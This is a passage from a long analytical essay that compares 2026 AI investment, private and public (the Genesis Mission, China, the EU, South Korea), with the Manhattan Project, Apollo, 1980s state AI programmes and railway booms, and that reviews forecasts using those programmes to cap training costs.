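The cost of one successful training run leaves out the experiments before it, the failed attempts and the researchers' pay, all of which the Manhattan Project's accounts include. That cost helps show who can afford to train a model, but a developer's total annual spending is the fairer figure to compare with a government programme.

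The table compares each layer with the peak-year shares of 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and just under 0.5% for Apollo. Shares of world output use market exchange rates.

| Layer | Spending in 2026 | Share of US GDP | Share of world output | Compared with the two programmes' peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI build-out, worldwide | Almost $1 trillion | | A little over 0.8% | Three to six times their shares of world output |
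| AI build-out, United States | About $440 billion a year in the third quarter | 1.3% | | About three times |
| Five technology companies' capital expenditure | Over $800 billion | 2.4%, of which 1.7% to 1.8% in the United States | 0.7% | About four times, counting only the American part |
| Five frontier developers' compute | Perhaps $165 to $190 billion, probably an overestimate | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.14% to 0.16% | About equal |
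| OpenAI and Anthropic's compute | $71 to $83 billion | 0.21% to 0.25% | 0.06% to 0.07% | About half |
| One training run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | $0.14 to $1.4 billion | 0.0004% to 0.004% | 0.0001% to 0.001% | A hundredth or less |

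## How large are governments' own AI programmes?

Companies pay for nearly all the AI build-out in the United States. The federal government's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has commitments of just over $5 billion, which would be about 0.015% of GDP even if agencies spent it all in one year. At its peak, the Manhattan Project's share of GDP was more than 25 times as large. China and South Korea appear to put far more public money into AI relative to their economies. Most state AI programmes of the 1980s were smaller than Genesis.

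### The programmes of the 1980s

Japan started the first of these programmes in 1982. Its trade ministry wanted a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from facts and logical rules and understand ordinary language. Early reports put the government's budget at around ¥100 billion over ten years, but the ministry spent about ¥54 billion. The shortfall looks much smaller in dollars because the yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar over the decade.

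The plan alarmed other governments. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain began the Alvey programme. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, which funded joint research between companies and universities in different countries. Alvey and ESPRIT also covered chips and software engineering, so only part of their budgets went to AI.

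| Programme | Years | Budget | Average share of GDP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion, all public | About 0.0014% | Working parallel computers that found no market |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion, all public | 0.002% | Advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, but not the intelligent machines it promised |
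| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million public | Just under 0.02%, or 0.01% counting public money | Closer ties between companies and universities, few successful products |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it public | 0.009%, or 0.004% counting public money | Shared technical standards, while European computer makers kept losing ground |

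Even Britain's Alvey programme took, on average, less than a twentieth of the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, took roughly a hundred times the share that Japan's Fifth Generation project did.

More money would probably not have saved the Japanese project. Its engineers built most of the hardware they had planned, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the specialised machines lost their advantage. Reasoning from hand-written rules also turned out to be a poor way to make computers understand language. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, but few people took it.

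### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Members of his administration compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo (McKenzie, 2025). The Department of Energy said the mission would double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the energy secretary to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform", a shared system that gives researchers computing power, AI models and the government's scientific data.

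The mission mostly applies AI to science and funds projects of ordinary size. It chose 297 projects in its first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million. One team will simulate a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures, and a third will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. None of these three projects is an attempt to build a more capable general-purpose AI system, although the department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

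### Pledges, requests and appropriations

The mission began without a defined budget. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

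Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for the Genesis Mission across three of the department's offices. In late November Congress had not yet passed a budget for the year, and the department was running on a temporary extension of the previous year's funding, due to expire on 11 December. Before the mission began, the tax and spending law of July 2025 provided $150 million for AI models at the department.

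Most of the $5 billion is therefore probably money that agencies already had or expected to get and have now assigned to AI. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His denial concerns the Department of Energy, but about 15 agencies have made commitments. Without a large new appropriation, an agency that spends more on AI has to spend less on something else. For the Moon programme, by contrast, Congress let NASA's yearly outlays grow about eightfold between 1961 and 1966.

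Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, as computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model). Microsoft's contribution is typical. Its $60 million consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). If companies value their credits at retail prices, the contributions cost them less than $2.5 billion, and adding that figure to the agencies' $5 billion would exaggerate the mission's size.

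None of these sums measures money already spent. The agencies' $5 billion has no stated end date. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", and if the agencies spread the money over ten years, it would be 0.0015% of GDP a year, about the same as Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### The mission's computers

The mission's first large new computer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project separated its uranium. OLCF, the supercomputing centre there, gives it more than 4,000 AMD chips, which can together perform 20 × 10^18 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic used for training. An Nvidia H100 manages about 2 × 10^15, so

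20 × 10^18 ÷ 2 × 10^15 = 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Only half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the rest goes to AMD, which helped pay for the machine, and to customers who buy time on it. The mission therefore gets about 5,000 H100-equivalents from Lux, whereas OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Larger machines are coming. Argonne, a national laboratory near Chicago, expected a system with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026 and is planning another, Solstice, with 100,000. A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so Solstice would have about a seventh of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Oak Ridge is due to receive a second machine, Discovery, in 2028. TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* puts Lux and Discovery together at more than $1 billion, which includes both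 public and private money.

### Other federal spending on AI

The Genesis Mission is only part of the federal effort. Federal AI research came to roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, or 0.01% of GDP, according to the government's cross-agency accounts. That total overlaps with the mission's $5 billion, because many of the same agencies fund both, and it leaves out some military work.

Military budgets are larger but harder to interpret. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even if all of that counted as AI, federal AI spending would total about $16 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. The private build-out costs more than 25 times as much.

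### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a far more ambitious project than Genesis. It asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop and acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's suppliers the highest priority for materials. The Commission named no budget, so the proposal's cost as a share of GDP can't be compared with the Manhattan Project's.

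Congress has not created the programme. Its closest step has been to require the Pentagon, in the annual defence law of December 2025, to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and recommend policy on it.

The US executive branch has mainly helped companies to build for themselves. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion of private money in data centres. He later ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or at most $800 million in total. The contracts pay for the use of AI systems in military work and give the government no control over what the companies develop. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme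 modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The order that launched the Genesis Mission a year later also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim is to use AI to speed up scientific research.

### China

China's government pays for a much larger part of its country's AI investment. Bank of America forecast that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, of which the government would supply up to 400 billion. China's GDP that year was about 140 trillion yuan, so

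400 billion ÷ 140 trillion = 0.29% of GDP.

That is about three quarters of the Manhattan Project's peak share. On these figures, the state paid for 57% to 67% of the total and private companies paid the rest.

A bank's forecast is weak evidence for such a striking number. Public money is also hard to define in China, where local governments, state banks and state-owned telephone companies all help pay for data centres. Records of share purchases suggest a smaller effort. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the Chinese government's venture capital funds, which invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, although investment was heavier in the later years and the total excludes loans, subsidies and the state's own data centres.

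China's announced funds are also a poor guide to yearly spending. In early 2025 the state set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, which would be about 0.004% of GDP a year if it invested the money over ten years. Officials then announced a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, but they meant it to last 20 years, cover other technologies such as quantum computing, and include money from local governments and private investors.

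### Europe, South Korea and Japan

The European Union plans to build "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that there would be seven, costing about €30 billion in total, Xinhua reported. Under the EU's rules, its budget covers up to 17% of the construction cost, and the host countries at least match that contribution. If the EU pays the full 17% and the countries match it exactly, public funding will be about €10 billion, and companies will pay the rest. Spread over five years, the public funding would be 0.01% of the EU's GDP a year, the same share of GDP as Britain's public funding for the Alvey programme.

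South Korea has a much larger budget for its size. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, triple the previous year's amount and about 0.37% of GDP. Much of this pays for training workers and helping businesses adopt AI, so the budget covers more than frontier AI development. Japan has promised more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030, or roughly 0.2% of GDP a year, much of it for chip factories.

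The next table shows the size of each programme relative to the economy's GDP and private AI investment. The private figure for the United States is the build-out of about $440 billion a year. For China it is the private part of Bank of America's forecast, and for the EU it is the €150 billion that investors pledged in 2025 to spend on AI over five years. The table has no comparable private figure for South Korea.

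| Programme | Public money | Status | Share of GDP in a year | Relative to private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, all agencies | Over $5 billion | Pledged | 0.015%, if spent in one year | About 1% |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | $468 million | Not enacted | 0.0014% | 0.1% |
| US federal AI research | About $3 billion a year | Budgeted | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| China, all government AI investment | Up to 400 billion yuan in 2025 | Forecast | 0.29% | 130% to 200% |
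| China, national AI fund | 60 billion yuan | Committed, assumed over ten years | 0.004% | 2% to 3% |
| EU gigafactories, public part | About €10 billion | Planned, assumed over five years | 0.01% | 7% |
| South Korea, AI budget | 10.1 trillion won in 2026 | Proposed | 0.37% | |

### Who pays whom

In the 1940s and 1960s, the American government paid companies to work on its large programmes. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In 1962 the government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme, and in 1966 it still bought about half. It funded about two thirds of the country's research and development across all fields in 1964, and now funds less than a fifth.

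In AI, most of the money comes from companies. OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 is ten times the total that federal agencies have pledged to the Genesis Mission, and a third of the mission's promised resources come from companies. The government can still influence developers through contracts, permits and export rules, but its funding gives it little power over them, since its largest AI contracts are worth less than 1% of what OpenAI spends on compute in a year.

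China is closer to the older American pattern in who pays for buildings and chips, but differs in who decides what to develop. The Chinese state spreads its money over thousands of companies and many local governments, and the best-known Chinese models come from private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times as much as the national AI fund holds.

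## Does the comparison measure like with like?

The comparison is only partly like with like. People usually compare the whole AI build-out with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, two government programmes that each had a single goal. Critics object that AI money comes from different sources, buys different things and goes on equipment that wears out faster. Some of these objections are weaker than they look, because the two earlier programmes had similar features.

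### Production and research

Most spending on the AI build-out goes to capacity rather than research. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and much of that goes to running models for customers. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to compute for research and development and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. OpenAI's accounts put research and development at about $19 billion of the $34 billion it spent that year, according to 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

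The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on plants and only 4% at Los Alamos. But it could not test a bomb without the material those plants made, so building them was part of developing the weapon. The nearest equivalent to those plants in AI is the computing that developers use for experiments and training. A data centre that serves customers is more like the American bomb plants of the 1950s, which made material for thousands of further warheads.

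Research is harder to separate from serving customers in AI because the same chips can do both. A developer can move chips from customers to research within days, whereas the Manhattan Project built its Oak Ridge plants for a single purpose. The build-out therefore overstates the scale of current research, but it gives some idea of how much computing developers could switch to research.

### Rivals who repeat each other's work

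A state programme has one plan, while AI companies duplicate one another's research and keep the results secret. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that wartime America could direct nearly all the relevant experts towards one goal, whereas AI researchers work for companies with different incentives. The contrast is real, but they overstate how many experts the wartime project brought together, since it probably employed no more than a quarter of American physicists.

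A simple formula shows how much duplication could matter. Suppose there are *n* developers of equal size, and a share *d* of each one's research repeats what all the others do:

research without repeats = total research × (1 − *d* + *d* ÷ *n*)

If half of each developer's research is the same work the other four are doing, a single well-run project could do all the research for 60% of the five companies' combined cost, or $60 billion instead of $100 billion. Nobody has measured how much of their research actually overlaps.

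State programmes duplicate work too, as Groves did with his rival uranium plants. Trying several methods raises the chance that one works. But Groves could see every team's results and combine them, while OpenAI cannot build on results that Anthropic keeps secret.

Rivalry may also raise total spending. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that companies in a winner-takes-all research race together invest more than they would if they cooperated. Duplication is a reason to lower estimates of what AI research spending achieves, but not estimates of the resources it takes from the rest of the economy.

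OpenAI now plans to spend more on compute in one year than the entire Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation, so Martin and Halina's claim that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's funding is out of date. As a share of GDP, however, OpenAI's planned spending is still well under half of the Manhattan Project's peak.

### Revenue and political will

Apollo earned nothing, so its budget depended on Congress every year, whereas AI developers can spend more as their sales grow. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. According to the investment research company Sacra, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

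AI spending could last longer than spending on a government programme. Stine found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose and then fell quickly. Apollo had also met its goal once astronauts had walked on the Moon, but a company with a profitable product has no such reason to stop.

For now, though, much of the money comes from investors. OpenAI spent nearly three dollars for every dollar it took in during 2025, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Even Anthropic has, by Mowshowitz's count, committed to about $800 billion of future compute, roughly twelve times its current annual revenue.

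AI development therefore depends on investors' confidence much as Apollo depended on political will. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's contracts to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the frontier developers, but it did so in August, before AI shares fell in the autumn. A government can also get through a bad year by taxing and borrowing, while a loss-making company may be unable to raise the money it needs.

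### Short-lived chips

AI hardware loses value quickly because it wears out and better chips replace it. Wachter and Wachter assume a useful life of about four years, modelled as a loss of 25% of the remaining value each year. On their figures, the five largest technology companies will have invested about $1.67 trillion between 2022 and the end of 2026. About $1.28 trillion of that value would remain at the end of the period, falling to about $400 billion after four more years without further investment. These estimates are somewhat too low, since about a third of the cost of a new AI campus goes on buildings and power equipment, which last much longer.

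Depreciation is a good reason not to treat many years of accumulated AI spending as a lasting asset. It matters much less for a single year, because making a chip bought in 2026 uses labour and materials that year, however long the chip lasts. Apollo's hardware was even shorter-lived, as each Saturn V's first stage burned for less than three minutes and then fell into the ocean.

### What wartime dollars leave out

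The Manhattan Project did not pay the full price of everything it used. Groves could give its orders the highest wartime priority, so suppliers filled them before those of other customers. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver to wind the magnets at the Y-12 uranium plant. The silver was worth more than $300 million, about 14% of the project's recorded cost, but the accounts include only the expense of working with it.

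AI companies, by contrast, have to outbid other buyers. The price of computer memory more than tripled in a year, according to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026). The procurement-software company Lightsource (2026) cites an estimate by RBC, a Canadian bank, that higher memory prices account for about a third of this year's increase in large technology companies' capital expenditure. On Wachter and Wachter's totals, that third is about $125 billion, so about a sixth of the five companies' spending in 2026 went to higher prices rather than more equipment.

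Both effects make AI look larger relative to the Manhattan Project in dollars than it is in materials and labour. Adding the silver's full value to the Manhattan Project's cost and removing the rise in memory prices from the American AI build-out's would reduce the ratio between them from about three to a little over two. The true correction is probably larger, because nobody has estimated the dollar value of the priority orders.

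### Threat, goal and customer

Stine compared research programmes in four ways, only one of which was money. The others were whether people perceived a threat, whether the programme had a clear goal, and who the customer was. She used them to explain why energy research had gone less well than the Manhattan Project and Apollo despite its large budget.

| Criterion | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research | Frontier AI development |
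|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | A German bomb | Soviet lead in space | Expensive, insecure oil | Commercial rivals, and China for some officials |
| Goal | Build a bomb | Land people on the Moon and return them | Several, sometimes in conflict | More capable systems, with no agreed end point |
| Customer | Government | Government | Private buyers | Mostly private buyers |

In AI, the perceived threat for some American officials is that China will gain a military advantage, while for the companies it is losing to each other. Fear of competitors can lead to a great deal of private spending, but it gives a legislature much less reason to raise taxes or divert scarce materials.

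Frontier AI development also has a less clear goal than the older programmes had. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test explosion that it had succeeded, whereas researchers do not agree on how they would recognise artificial general intelligence. Developers have many narrower targets, such as a system that can do AI research by itself, but reaching one would probably lead them to spend more.

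AI, like energy research, develops products for private customers. Stine regarded this as a weakness of energy research, because new energy technologies had to compete with cheap oil and a government that backed one of them risked choosing badly. AI products already sell in large volumes without a government guarantee, so private customers have helped AI more than they helped synthetic fuels.

### Railways and other infrastructure booms

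If AI is mostly private construction for private customers, earlier infrastructure booms may be a better comparison. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the AI build-out resembles railways, electrification and telecommunications, because each required building a huge physical network before anyone knew how much demand there would be. Wachter and Wachter call the American railways the closest historical parallel. Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated.

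| Boom | Period | Share of GDP | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | Nearly 7% | Peak year | Campbell and Turner, cited by Lightsource |
| American railways | 1880s | About 6% | Peak | Kedrosky, cited by Williams |
| American railways | 1870s and 1880s | About 4% | Typical level | Lightsource |
| American railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| American interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
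| American telecommunications | Late 1990s | About 1.5% | Peak | Wachter and Wachter |
| American electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| American telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| American AI build-out | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | Current rate | Furman |

The railway figures differ partly because the pace of railway building varied widely from year to year. American companies laid fewer than 2,000 miles of track in 1875, after a financial crisis, and about 13,000 in 1887, so an average of 2.4% and a peak of 6% could both be correct. Britain's figure is higher because it describes a single year of a speculative mania in a smaller economy.

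Timing does not explain the whole difference. If American railways took 4% of output throughout the 1870s and 1880s, the average from 1865 to 1890 would be at least 3.1%, even if nobody had built anything in the other six years. The 4% and 2.4% must therefore come from different definitions or data. One estimate may include locomotives, land or repairs that the other leaves out. Nobody compiled national accounts at the time, so economic historians have also had to reconstruct total output, and their estimates differ.

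The highway figure has a similar problem. American GDP from 1956 to 1973 totalled about $14 trillion, and 1.6% of that is around $230 billion. The final official cost estimate for the entire interstate network, made in 1991, was only $129 billion. The 1.6% must therefore cover highway building of all kinds, and the interstates alone took a much smaller share of GDP.

Apricitas claims that the AI boom is far larger than the broadband, electricity and interstate booms were at their peaks. Its measure, about 3.5% of GDP, includes all American investment in software as well as data centres and computers. Software accounts for about three quarters of that total, and much of it would exist without AI. On Furman's narrower measure, AI is above the averages for electrification and telecommunications but slightly below the telecommunications peak.

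Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, accepts that the railways were larger but thinks they were a different kind of investment. At a conference in Berkeley in August 2026, he called AI the biggest scientific bet civilisation had ever made and said that "the railroads were not a scientific bet", according to Lightsource. Engineers knew how to build railways, and the only doubt was whether they would make money.

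Sekhon is right about the research. Martin and Halina similarly argue that the atomic bomb rested on decades of nuclear physics, whereas AI has no comparable theory of intelligence. But developers have long seen models improve as they add computing power, and much of the build-out relies on that continuing. By contrast, a data centre that runs an existing model for paying customers is a bet on demand, as a railway was. Sekhon said that AI revenue could not yet support the spending.

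Railways also show that the people who fund infrastructure may not be the ones who benefit from it. Britain's network was valuable for a century, but dividends collapsed and many of its original investors lost heavily. American telephone and internet companies spent more than $444 billion in five years around 2000. Many went bankrupt, but their unused fibre later carried the growth of the internet. Surplus AI chips, by contrast, would be worth much less by the time demand caught up.

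### What AI investment reveals about expectations

One advantage of private investment as evidence is that it reveals what companies expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until they expect the last dollar to earn just enough to cover its cost. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to how productive it expects that equipment to be, so an unusually large jump in investment implies an equally unusual jump in expected productivity.

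They start with the $155 billion that the five largest technology companies invested in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that productivity jumps by a factor *X* and that the companies expand their equipment by the same factor in 2024. That year's investment replaces the worn-out quarter of the old stock and adds the new equipment, and in each of the next three years the companies replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 is therefore

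$620 billion × (1.75*X* − 0.75).

Actual and forecast investment for those years totals $2,452 billion, which makes *X* about 2.7. The companies are investing as if AI had made this part of the economy 2.7 times as productive. That increase alone would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030, and further increases of the same size would add much more.

The result depends heavily on 2027, for which Wachter and Wachter made their own estimate of $1,090 billion because no company had published one. If 2027 spending only matched this year's $755 billion, *X* would be about 2.4. They also acknowledge that the companies could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the 1990s, or that they could all be building for the same customers, whom only one company will win. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. Across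 the five companies, the factor still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

A state budget does not show how much profit anyone expects, because a lack of expected profit does not stop a government from spending. The eightfold growth in NASA's outlays in the early 1960s reflects how much Congress wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, not how much anyone expected Moon landings to earn. The leaders of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was building, so they could not have judged its likely returns.

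Profit is not the only motive in AI either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its work affects and a stated public benefit. Wachter and Wachter's method suits the large listed companies they studied better than it suits Anthropic.

### A matched pairing

It is fairer to compare AI research with Apollo and AI construction with the railways. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about 0.06% of American GDP. Apollo's share in its peak year was roughly eight times as large, at just under 0.5%.

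The five frontier developers may be spending $165 to $190 billion on compute in 2026, a range that can serve as a starting point for an estimate but is probably too high. Based on Anthropic's latest costs, which Sacra puts at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, the figure would be about $180 billion.

Research took about 60% of the compute that Anthropic used for research and customers in 2025. Its sales have grown so much since then that the share may now be lower, so a range of 40% to 60% is reasonable:

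$180 billion × 40% to 60% = $72 to $108 billion, or 0.21% to 0.32% of GDP.

Researchers' pay might add a few hundredths of a percent of GDP. Frontier AI research therefore takes perhaps half to three quarters of the share of GDP that Apollo took at its peak.

For construction, the American build-out is currently 1.3% of GDP, a little over half the railways' average of 2.4% and between a fifth and a third of the higher railway figures of 4% to 6%. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average above the railways' 2.4% for 2025 to 2032, at about 2.8% in the March version of his paper and 3.63% in the September version. For now, AI is smaller in both pairings, and it exceeds Apollo only when the whole build-out is compared with that single research programme.

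## How have forecasters used past programmes to cap AI spending?

Forecasters have mostly used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate the most that anyone would pay for a single training run, usually about 1% of American GDP. The largest runs so far have probably cost less than a hundredth of that, so the limit is untested. Total AI spending is much higher, with the American build-out alone now at 1.3% of GDP.

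### The method

The calculation needs three numbers: what the largest AI experiment costs now, how fast that cost is rising, and a spending ceiling.

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise

The logarithm counts how many times the cost can rise tenfold before it reaches the ceiling. If the largest experiment costs $1 million and the ceiling is $1 billion, the cost can rise tenfold three times. At one tenfold rise every two years, the growth has to stop within six years. This is the latest date the trend can end, but growth may stop much earlier for other reasons, and the formula cannot predict spending after that.

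### Carey's forecast

In July 2018 Carey applied this method to a trend that OpenAI had just published. The computation used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017. Because the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising slightly more slowly than its computation, by a factor of ten every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

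Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. DeepMind had reportedly trained it on hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects shared those machines. The final run would also have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google paid about a tenth of that internally. His $10 million estimate also allows for the experiments before the final run.

For the ceiling he chose the richest possible buyer, the American government, and assumed it would pay at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. He took the 1% from the Manhattan Project. Then

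log10($200 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4.3 tenfold rises

4.3 × 1.13 to 1.39 years = 4.9 to 6.0 years.

The trend therefore had to end by mid-2024. Private companies would run out of money sooner. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so Carey used that figure as the ceiling for a company's spending.

The 1% figure is the Manhattan Project's total cost divided by one year's GDP, so the table also gives the result for the project's actual peak annual spending, 0.4% of GDP.

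| Ceiling | Tenfold rises left | Years left from July 2018 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| $80 billion, or 0.4% of GDP | 3.9 | 4.4 to 5.4 | Late 2022 to late 2023 |
| $20 billion, one large company's research budget | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |

Lowering the ceiling by 60% means spending would reach it only five to seven months sooner. A small error in Carey's arithmetic shifts that date by about as much. Computation was rising tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 tenfold rises a year, but he subtracted the fall in prices from 0.97 instead of 1.03. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion in 4.5 to 5.5 years.

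The ceiling matters more when costs grow slowly. Lowering it from 1% to 0.4% cuts it by a factor of 2.5 whatever the growth rate, and if costs take five years to rise tenfold, they reach the lower ceiling about two years sooner.

Carey also considered whether specialised chips would make computing a thousand times cheaper. That would keep the trend affordable for another three or four years, so his full range was 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a House committee that he expected the trend to last five more years. Carey called this bold, since by then companies would have dropped out and the government could have kept up for only about another year.

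### Cotra's 1% for one training run

Ajeya Cotra used the same ceiling in 2020 but expected spending to approach it much more slowly. Her biological anchors report for the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to predict when someone could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. She used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate the computation required. Then she forecast how far computing prices would fall, how much algorithms would improve and how much a developer would spend.

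Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. She based these figures on what companies could afford. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company might be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. She used past programmes only to set a long-term limit, capping the cost of a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once spending reached that cap, it could grow only as fast as GDP.

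In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes Cotra's reason for the cap. Cotra put the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Both figures look too high. The entire Manhattan Project cost about 1% of 1944 GDP. Apollo's four best-funded years cost $11.1 billion in Orloff's table, or about 1.4% of 1966 GDP, and adding a share of the overhead would still leave the total under 2%.

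The bigger problem is that Cotra's 1% covers only the computing for one final run, while the costs of the old programmes cover everything. She thought the full cost of an AI project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might be 2 to 10 times the cost of its final run. If that ratio held for a run costing 1% of GDP, the whole project would cost 2% to 10% of GDP. That entire range is above her figure for the Manhattan Project, and most of it is above her figure for Apollo.

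The cap of 1% of GDP had little effect on Ajeya Cotra's results. Her model assumes that spending on a training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, so it would not reach the cap until the late 2040s. Her median date for affordable transformative AI was originally 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) followed Cotra in treating 1% of GDP, by then $233 billion, as an important threshold. It estimated the training costs of 124 systems and found that they had about tripled each year since 2009. If that trend continued, a training run would cost $233 billion in 2032. Its best guess was 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062, because the costs of the largest systems had grown by only about 60% a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.4% of GDP would bring the 2032 date forward by ten months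 and the 2040 date by two years.

### Lohn and Musser's milestones

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used past programmes to show that the growth in training compute reported by OpenAI was impossible to sustain. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) priced that growth at Google's cloud rates. They calculated that the cost of a single training run would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, and that of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. It would pass a year's spending on Apollo in October 2024 and American GDP in June 2026. If the amount of computation a dollar bought doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only slightly later, in May 2027.

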